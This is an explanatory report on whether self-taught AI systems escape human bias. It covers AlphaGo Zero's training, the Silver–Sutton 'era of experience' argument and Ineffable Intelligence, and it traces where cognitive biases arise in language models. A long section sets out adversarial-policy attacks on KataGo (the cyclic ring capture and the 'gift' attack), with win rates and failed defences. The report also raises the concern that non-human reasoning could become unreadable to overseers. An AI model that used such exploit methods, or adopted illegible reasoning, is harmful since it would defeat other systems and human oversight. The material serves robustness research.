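# AI systems that learn without human data: human bias, understandability and trust

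## What does it mean for an AI system to learn without human data?

Most AI systems in wide use learned from human data, meaning examples, labels or ratings that people produce and developers use in training. This includes books, web pages, captioned photographs, records of expert games, and paid raters' opinions on which of two answers is better. A smaller group of systems uses little human data or, in a few cases, none. These systems learn by acting, observing the results and adjusting. The best known are game programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2017 to learn the board game Go without any records of human games. Developers have since applied related methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

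Builders of AI systems that learn without human data often claim that a system that does not copy people escapes their errors, their prejudices and the limits of their knowledge. Some also concede that such a system may become harder for people to understand. Both claims contain words with several meanings, and the phrase "without human data" sounds more absolute than the practice it describes.

### How training works

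A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the systems discussed here, the network serves as a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action or word. Given a board position or the start of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move or word.

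In supervised learning, developers show the network a situation together with what a person did in it, and adjust the numbers so that the person's choice becomes more probable. A Go program might study positions from expert games, for instance, and learn to predict the expert's move. Pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, does much the same on a vast scale: the model learns to predict the next word of mostly human-written text. (Specialists call this self-supervised, because nobody has to label the text by hand.)

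Critics say that learning from human data puts a ceiling on performance, and the arithmetic of supervised learning explains why. The usual penalty for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the human's choice. Suppose strong players in some position choose a natural-looking move 70% of the time and a better but odder one 30% of the time. Averaged over many games, the penalty is smallest when the network assigns exactly 70% and 30%, regardless of which move wins. The network can still outplay the average person it copies, since always choosing the most popular move filters out individual mistakes, but in this position it would then never play the better move, which the human players choose 30% of the time.

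A network can learn from human ratings instead of human examples. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score r. In the common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a two-point lead means about 88%. The original network then trains to produce answers that score highly. For example, a chatbot may become more polite because raters preferred polite answers.

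That last step is an example of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Actions that earn more reward, a number that records how well the system did, become more likely. For example, a walking robot might earn a point for every metre and try many gaits before settling on one. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, describes a system that learns to maximise a reward set by its trainer. Reinforcement learning does not require a particular source for the reward, so the trainer can base it on ratings, a game score or a measurement. In the Go position above, a reward for winning would make the program more likely to play the odder move, provided it tried that move often enough to find out that it works.

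Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. For example, a chess program that begins with random moves always has an opponent of its own strength, even as it improves.

Outside games, there is often no opponent or final score. In some subjects, a verifiable reward can replace them. A fixed check computes this reward without human judgment. For example, a program might give a language model 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Models trained this way usually write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning can take any form that helps the model get the answer right.

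Many developers penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy. The standard measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy p and a reference q, it is the sum, over all possible actions, of p × ln(p/q), and it is zero when the two agree everywhere. If the reference picks each of two moves half the time and the policy picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The system then trains to maximise its reward minus some multiple of this figure. When the reference is a model of human play or human writing, the penalty lets human data influence the result even if that stage of training uses no new human examples.

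### Where people enter training

People can influence an AI system's training at seven points: the rules of the task, the reward, the architecture (the layout of the network and of any search procedure around it), the examples, the ratings, the choice of tasks, and the evaluation used to decide whether training worked. Only the examples, the ratings and any labels, such as the answers in an answer key, are human data.

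The table compares five systems. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero is its successor. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and Atari video games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model whose reasoning the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with verifiable rewards in 2025.

| Where people enter | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | MuZero | Chat model trained on human ratings | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
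|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules of Go | Rules of Go | In the simulator, but not in the planner | Guidelines for raters | Fixed answer format |
| Reward | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win or loss, or game score | Model of raters' preferences | Correct answer in the right format |
| Architecture | Yes, with hand-made Go features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examples | Expert games | None | None | Pre-training text and sample answers | Pre-training text and answer keys |
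| Ratings | None | None | None | Yes | None |
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Matches against professionals | Matches against earlier versions | Earlier programs and human scores | Human judges and written tests | Mathematics, science and coding tests |

Removing human data therefore clears at most two of the seven rows. AlphaGo Zero and MuZero clear both. MuZero also plans ahead without being given the rules, because it learns to predict the results of its moves, but people still wrote the simulator that it plays in and that determines the winner. DeepSeek-R1-Zero clears less than its name suggests. The "zero" means that it was given no human-written worked solutions between pre-training and reinforcement learning, but it had already learned from an enormous body of human text during pre-training.

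Some systems learn partly from human data. David Silver, who formerly led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, describe one in their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more, about a thousand for every human one, by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The ratio doesn't show how much the human proofs still shape the generated ones, since the human proofs came first and determined where the search began.

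In a footnote, the two authors acknowledge that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.

### What "bias" can mean

People writing about this subject use "bias" in at least three senses. One is imitation bias, meaning the habits, errors and limits that a system picks up by copying people. For example, a Go program has imitation bias if it neglects a good opening because the experts whose games it learned from never played that opening.

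Social bias means treating or describing groups of people in systematically different ways, as when a language model writes warmer references for men than for women with the same record. Cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement of the kind psychologists find in people, such as anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number in the question.

These kinds of bias overlap, because a language model can pick up both social and cognitive bias by copying text. But a finding about one may not apply to the others. A Go program can have a lot of imitation bias but no social bias, because the game involves no social groups. The reverse case is less obvious and matters more in practice. An agent that has never seen a human example, and is rewarded for sales revenue, could discover that quoting higher prices in certain neighbourhoods increases revenue. Its bias would come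 from the reward and from the society in which the agent earned it.

### What "understandable" can mean

In its simplest sense, understandability concerns written reasoning. Legibility is how easily a person can read and check what a system writes on the way to its answer. A chain of thought in plain English is more legible than one that switches between languages or uses its own abbreviations. Faithfulness, a separate property, is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A model might reach its answer another way and then write out a clean derivation, which would be legible but misleading.

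Game programs don't write out any reasoning, so neither term applies to them. People can hope to explain the programs' strategies, however. A chess coach can do this without looking inside the network, for example by seeing that a program gave up a pawn to shut a bishop out of play.

Researchers can also try to trace the internal computation. For example, they might find the part of a network that represents a threat to the king, then alter it to see whether the chosen move changes. Interpretability is the extent to which people can work out what a system represents and why it acts as it does. It includes both this work and the explanation of strategies. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since a coach's explanation may be wrong about the mechanism, and a researcher may understand one small mechanism without being able to say why the program played as it did.

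AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language, so a computer can verify every line. Silver and Sutton say that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. A reader could be certain that such a proof is correct and still not understand the idea behind it.

### The argument for leaving human data behind

Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used or soon will use most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They also argue that existing human data, by definition, doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They want systems to learn "predominantly" from experience, meaning data that a system generates by interacting with an environment.

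The authors object to human ratings because a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call prejudgement. An expert who reads a cake recipe and calls it good has prejudged it, while a person who eats the cake and reports on the taste has measured a consequence. The authors argue that training on prejudgements leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover a better strategy if the rater fails to see its merit. They propose "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the environment, such as a heart rate, an exam result or the measured strength of a material.

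If raters consistently mark down a good but strange idea, training will make that idea rarer. This argument is sound, but it is unclear how far it applies outside games. The authors' evidence of what unaided learning can do comes largely from game-playing systems, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose new strategies changed how people play chess and Go. They also acknowledge that game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems in the world.

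"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a system trained to imitate human thoughts or match expert answers may inherit "fallacious methods of thought", such as flawed assumptions and inherent biases. For example, a system that had learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, one from 1,000 years ago by theism, one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics and one from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. Each advance required people to make hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles.

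This is a claim about imitation bias, as defined above, with some bearing on cognitive bias. The passage doesn't discuss the treatment of social groups, so citing the essay as support for the view that self-taught systems will be fairer to people is a stretch. The claim also rests on history rather than an experiment, and the history supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. The physicists who went beyond Newton had all studied Newton, and they added contact with the world to what they had inherited. The essay itself describes an agent that tests "its inherited assumptions against reality", which implies that the agent also starts with inherited assumptions.

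The proposed rewards also depend partly on people. The grounded signals that Silver and Sutton list include likes, sales, income and profit, all of which record human choices and institutions. They also sketch how a user might steer such a system. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust the network. The system is thus optimised at two levels, with the user's feedback on top and the measured signals beneath. Silver and Sutton say that "a small amount of human data" may in this way support a large amount of autonomous learning. Their proposal therefore still uses human data, though much less of it and of a different kind.

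Silver and Sutton concede in one sentence, in the section on consequences, that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking "may also make future AI ..." They do not say which sense of "interpret" they mean or how much harder interpretation might become.

The sentence also pairs two changes that can happen separately, learning without human data and moving away from human modes of thinking. A language model can train on verifiable rewards alone and still reason in English, because it learned English in pre-training. Conversely, a model could learn from human answers and reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. The essay recommends moving away from human modes of thinking for a separate reason, arguing that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for computation and that more efficient ones "surely exist". To that extent, the loss of understandability would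 result from a design decision, whatever the source of the training data.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a company that takes the idea further than the essay did. Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, dates from November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind. Kahn reports that in April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first major investment). The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. The British government also invested through its fund Sovereign AI (2026), which offers the start-ups it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In September the company added six "cofounders", four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

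Ineffable Intelligence intends to build a "superlearner". In a press release of 16 June from Google Cloud (2026), its main supplier of computing power, the company describes a system that will discover all knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills, "without relying on human data". The company expects the system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then to surpass them. Huang and Lin, two partners at Sequoia, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the method uses no pre-training and no imitation. They have money in the company, and neither announcement reports a result.

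This goes well beyond learning "predominantly" from experience. A general-purpose system would, like AlphaGo Zero in the table, have empty rows for examples and ratings, but the other rows would still be filled. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and somebody has to build that world, decide what counts as success in it and judge the outcome.

The plan would also remove an advantage of today's language models, which can at least write their reasoning in a human language because they have read human text. If a system invented its own language, there would be no particular reason for that language to be English, and its builders would need some way to translate it. Its reasoning would therefore be harder to read than that of any language model that starts from pre-training.

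Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need to learn without human data. Silver regards large language models as fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, still think such models can achieve a great deal. Sutton agrees with Silver. He has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

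The announcements say little about safety. The Google Cloud release sets out no safety plan and does not mention interpretability. Nor do the statements by Sovereign AI and by Huang and Lin, who present "non-human strategies" for reasoning as an attraction. Silver said more about safety in the essay he wrote with Sutton before starting the company. They accept that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks". They write that an agent pursuing long-term goals in the world by itself gives people fewer chances to intervene, and so requires "a high bar of trust and responsibility".

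They also see benefits. Such an agent could detect that its behaviour was causing distress and change it. Its builders could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it caused much harm, although the authors add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment between what the system pursues and what people want. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement.

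The concession about interpretability affects the second of these benefits, because people can correct a reward gradually only if they notice problems while they are still small. Users of a fitness assistant probably would, since they feel its effects. If nobody can follow a system's strategies, the first visible sign of a problem might be the harm itself, and Silver and Sutton do not explain how the correction would work in that case.

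## Does self-play free a game-playing system from human bias?

The board game Go provides the best evidence for the claim that a self-taught system escapes human bias. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. People have studied the game for thousands of years and accumulated a lot of advice about it, some of which could be wrong.

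In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that its method was more powerful than earlier ones because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Testing this claim about imitation bias means asking whether copying people held the earlier programs back, and whether a program that copies nobody makes fewer mistakes or only different ones.

### How AlphaGo Zero trains

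*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes in the current position, the seven positions before it and whose turn it is. The network outputs p, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

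Before each move, the program improves on p with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. In training it runs 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation steps forward from the current position, always choosing the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus that grows with P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The bonus therefore favours moves that have a high probability but that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the path.

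Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, and together these probabilities are called π. Suppose the network gives two moves 80% and 20%, but the search finds that the first leads to trouble and visits it 400 times and the other 1,200 times. Then π is 25% and 75%. The program uses π to choose its move, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules determine the winner. For each position, the result z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

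The network then trains on positions from recent games. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. If v was 0.6 and the player lost, it comes to (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the player won, it is only 0.16.

The term −πᵀ log p penalises the network when its probabilities p differ from the search's probabilities π. It is the sum of each probability in π times the logarithm of the matching probability in p, with the sign reversed. In the example above, it is about 1.26 when p is 80% and 20%, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.56 when p reaches 25% and 75%.

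In c‖θ‖², θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001). This term penalises large values, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

No human move appears in the formula. The result z comes from the rules, π comes from the program's own search, and θ is the network itself. It is also easy to see where human data would go. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games for comparison, they used the same formula, but π gave 100% to the move that the human had played, and z was the result of the human game. (They also gave the forecast of the winner much less weight.)

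Each new version of the network plays 400 games against the best version so far and must win more than 55% of them to replace it. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. In three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself.

### What the matches can show

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with three opponents that had learned from people. The cleanest comparison is with a network that had the same architecture but learned to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. After three days of training, the human-trained network picked the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from a separate set of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-taught one. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training, so predicting expert moves well is a different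 skill from playing well.

Because the two networks had the same architecture, the result must come mostly from how they learned. However, the human-trained network learned from amateur games on KGS rather than the best human play, and it never went on to play against itself. The comparison therefore shows that self-play beats imitation alone, but not that human examples harm a system that later learns from self-play.

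The forecasts of who would win are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but the paper's table lists a larger error for that network, 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network. If the table is right, a network that had never seen a human game predicted these winners better than one trained on amateur play.

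The best-known result is AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours and ran on four of Google's specialised processors, while AlphaGo Lee used 48, so faster hardware cannot explain the score. But the score doesn't isolate the effect of starting with human games, as AlphaGo Lee did, because the systems differed in other ways too. AlphaGo Lee also used hand-made features of the board, had two separate networks of an older design, and judged positions partly by rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end.

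DeepMind also trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and rated the resulting players on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's type of network to AlphaGo Zero's added more than 600 points, and combining the separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions added about 600 more. Human data played no part in these gains, so a large part of the 100–0 margin may come from better engineering.

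AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it had the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. This is the best evidence that human input can hold back even a system that later learns by self-play, although the match doesn't show how much of the effect came from the human games rather than the features and rollouts.

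AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. AlphaGo Master gained 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee while still starting from human games, and AlphaGo Zero added another 327. At face value, about three-quarters of the improvement did not require giving up human data.

### Corner sequences and ladders

A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner of the board. Players usually learn joseki by heart, so any unquestioned habits in human Go are likely to be found there. Silver and colleagues tracked which joseki appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games as it trained. Without any human examples, the program arrived at five that are common among professionals. After 10 hours, it favoured a weak corner move. By 47 hours, its favourite was a corner invasion that professionals also often play. Later it switched to one of several variations that professionals had not known.

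The rediscoveries suggest that these joseki were more than habit, since a program with no human teacher also found them. The later switch is evidence of imitation bias in programs that copy people, because a network trained on human records would have given almost no probability to a variation that nobody played. However, the paper reports how often the program played each sequence, which does not show how much better the new ones were. AlphaGo Zero's play also still overlapped with human play. The larger, stronger network's first choice matched the professional's move 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller network's did.

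Professionals have since learned from the programs. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In one, KataGo opened with a long joseki (a standard corner sequence) of the kind that has spread since AlphaGo, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, attributed Shin's strong performance to ten years of training with AI. Human games from the 2020s therefore contain ideas that came from machines, and a network trained on them would pick up different habits from one trained on older games.

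Ladders show the opposite pattern. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a stone and the other keeps extending it, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The attacker captures the whole chain when it reaches the edge, unless another of the defender's stones lies in the chain's path. Beginners learn this early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only much later in training, which surprised its builders.

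This is probably because a person can learn a ladder as a rule, which is to follow the diagonal and see whether anything is in the way. AlphaGo Zero had to work it out from wins and losses, and the stone that decides a ladder may be on the far side of the board. Each layer of its network combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about that stone has to pass through many layers to reach the ladder. The delay did no lasting damage, but it shows that self-play can be slow to learn something that people find easy.

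### Human knowledge in the design

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected in 2017 that AlphaGo might contain "implicit knowledge that the programmers have about how to construct machines" for problems like Go. He wanted to see the approach tested in other domains. DeepMind said it was "confident that this approach is generalisable to a large number of domains".

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that remained. The program had the rules and an input whose shape matched the 19 by 19 board. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. The authors took the basic network design from image recognition, but left out advice that earlier programs had relied on, such as a ban on filling in the small enclosed spaces that keep one's own stones alive.

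DeepMind was right to be confident about the other games that MuZero learned, but those games also have a clear result, so MuZero's success at them answers only part of Marcus's objection.

The items on the list are also facts about Go, so they are not biases. But a design can still include an assumption that is only usually true. The layers in AlphaGo Zero's network build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which works well when the fate of a group depends on what is near it but might work badly for shapes that stretch across the board. Researchers tested this possibility after discovering a serious weakness in KataGo.

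### A weakness that self-play did not remove

KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, although its developer, David Wu, added some hand-made inputs, including one that marks stones that a ladder can capture. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, meaning a strategy that makes a particular opponent play badly. The policy played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply. It could not see or alter the numbers inside that network, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

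The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. This relied on the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, which give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not escape capture. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

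They repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious problem, the cyclic attack. The attacker builds a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

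More search helped KataGo less than might be expected. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any person, the attacker won 97.3% of games. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

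The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It wins by exploiting one specific error, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against KataGo and four other strong programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

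### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier study, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had grown to a few tenths of a percent of its games. The second was a nine-round arms race in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to resist. The third was a new Go program that the researchers built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives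 the main results, with one figure from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
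| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
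| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Every defence made attacks harder, but none stopped them. Although KataGo reliably learned to resist a fixed attack, a newly trained attacker found another that worked. Most of the new attacks were again cyclic, involving a ring of stones around another group. The ring can be large or small, tight or loose, and the group inside it can be alive or dead, in very many combinations. These differences barely matter to a person, but KataGo's training on some combinations did not carry over smoothly to the rest.

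The "gift" attack exploited a different kind of mistake. KataGo gave away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its network, which builds up from small neighbourhoods, had learned a local method for judging whether a group was safe, and that this method failed on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this with the vision transformer, which should have avoided the weakness if the network's design were the cause. The transformer had the weakness too. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another architecture would do better, but they regard self-play as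 a likely remaining cause.

### Why self-play can miss what people see

The training formula helps explain how this could happen. The network learns from the positions in its own games, so a mistake affects training in proportion to how often the position arises. If a kind of position never arises, the network can misjudge it completely without any effect on training.

In self-play, an error can also keep the program from reaching the positions that would expose it. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe. The opponent is a copy with the same wrong rating, so it doesn't try to surround the ring. The stones are never captured, and nothing corrects the rating. A different opponent might capture them, by accident or on purpose.

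Self-play programs try some unusual moves to avoid getting stuck. AlphaGo Zero, for example, adds random noise to its move probabilities at the start of each search. But capturing a large ring takes a long series of moves, most of which look pointless until the end. If it took ten moves and the program tried each with a probability of 1%, the full series would occur on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

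Search has a related problem. In AlphaGo Zero's formula, the bonus for trying a move depends on the probability the network assigns to it. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus 500 times smaller than one with a probability of 50%. The network also evaluates the positions that the search reaches, so a search that finds the right move may still undervalue it. This fits the finding that more search weakens the attack without removing it.

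An amateur who has never seen a ring like this can still handle it by counting the empty points next to the ring and those next to the stones around it, then working out which side will capture first. This method works for any group, however rare its shape.

Wang and colleagues show that opponents can exploit even a program as strong as KataGo. There were two reasons to expect otherwise. In theory, an idealised form of self-play should arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had expected real games such as Go to have fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among very strong players. Wang's and Tseng's teams both suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would take more resources but make it less likely that every player had the same blind spot.

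These experiments do not show that training on human games would have prevented the weakness. Strong players rarely let such rings form, so a network trained on their games might also have seen too few of them. A fair test would apply the same method of attack to an equally strong program trained on human games. KataGo's defence, however, did rely on human examples, because its own games had not supplied the cyclic positions it needed. Its developers wrote the first ones by hand and added others that online players had found.

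### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin's 2026 match is more recent evidence of how KataGo fares in ordinary play. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying he chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Pelrine's wins are an exception, but they depended on the cyclic attack. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The reports describe conventional fighting and territorial play, with no sign of a cyclic capture. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

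He told The Korea Times that AI's weakness seemed to be that it was "too perfect", because it does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. Self-play may explain this. KataGo's search evaluates moves as if the opponent will reply much as KataGo itself would, so it gives little value to a trap that might fool a tired person but not KataGo. A player that had learned from human games might be able to predict which mistakes people tend to make.

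KataGo's second move in the first game was an approach that people rarely play. Shin estimated that the move lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of his preparation useless.

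## Which human biases stay in a language model when human labels are removed?

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model trained on verifiable rewards usually starts with pre-training on human text, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. Removing human labels leaves out the sample answers and ratings that usually follow pre-training, but the text still influences the model. Whether a bias remains therefore depends largely on which training stage produced it.

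Researchers can investigate this because a few developers publish a copy of their model after every training stage. Two much-studied examples are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tulu-3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. Both follow the same sequence, beginning with pre-training, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on demonstrations, which are sample requests with good answers. Next, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable without a separate reward model. The last stage trains the model with verifiable rewards.

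### Biases from pre-training

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where language models' cognitive biases come from. They measured 32 biases by giving a model two versions of a question, one neutral and one with a biasing element. For anchoring, the neutral version asks what level of resources to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model errs in the direction psychologists expect of people.

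The researchers then fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, three times per combination with different random seeds. Tulu-2 contains conversations with an assistant, and Flan contains more than a thousand kinds of language task. Models that shared fine-tuning data should have similar scores if the biases came from that data, while models that shared a base should have similar scores if the biases came from pre-training.

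Models resembled each other more when they shared a base model than when they shared fine-tuning data. The researchers grouped the models each way and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model, 0.028 by fine-tuning data and 0.014 at random. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

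A score of 0.104 is still close to zero, so the groups overlap a good deal. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the text they learned from may not explain the whole difference. Chance also affects the scores, since the averages from the three repeated runs correlated only moderately with the scores of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

Itzhak and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on three measures of bias, and the base models showed little bias on any of them. One measure was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On invalid arguments, fine-tuning raised OLMo's score from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues therefore assume that pre-training leaves a latent bias that later training brings out. OLMo's score for the certainty effect, people's tendency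 to overvalue a sure outcome, fell from 0.00 to −0.13. This is the opposite of the human error, so a model that learns from human text can evidently still make mistakes that people don't.

### How demonstrations bring biases out

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked inside models to study their responses to cues. A cue is an addition to a question that points to a wrong answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B." A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong answer when the cue is added. Caving resembles human conformity, so it belongs with the cognitive biases.

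The researchers traced caving to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between places in the text. In three models, they reset eight of these heads to their output without the cue. This reversed between 69% and 92% of the switched answers in a test set, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The base models already had the same mechanism, and most of them followed cues in plain text.

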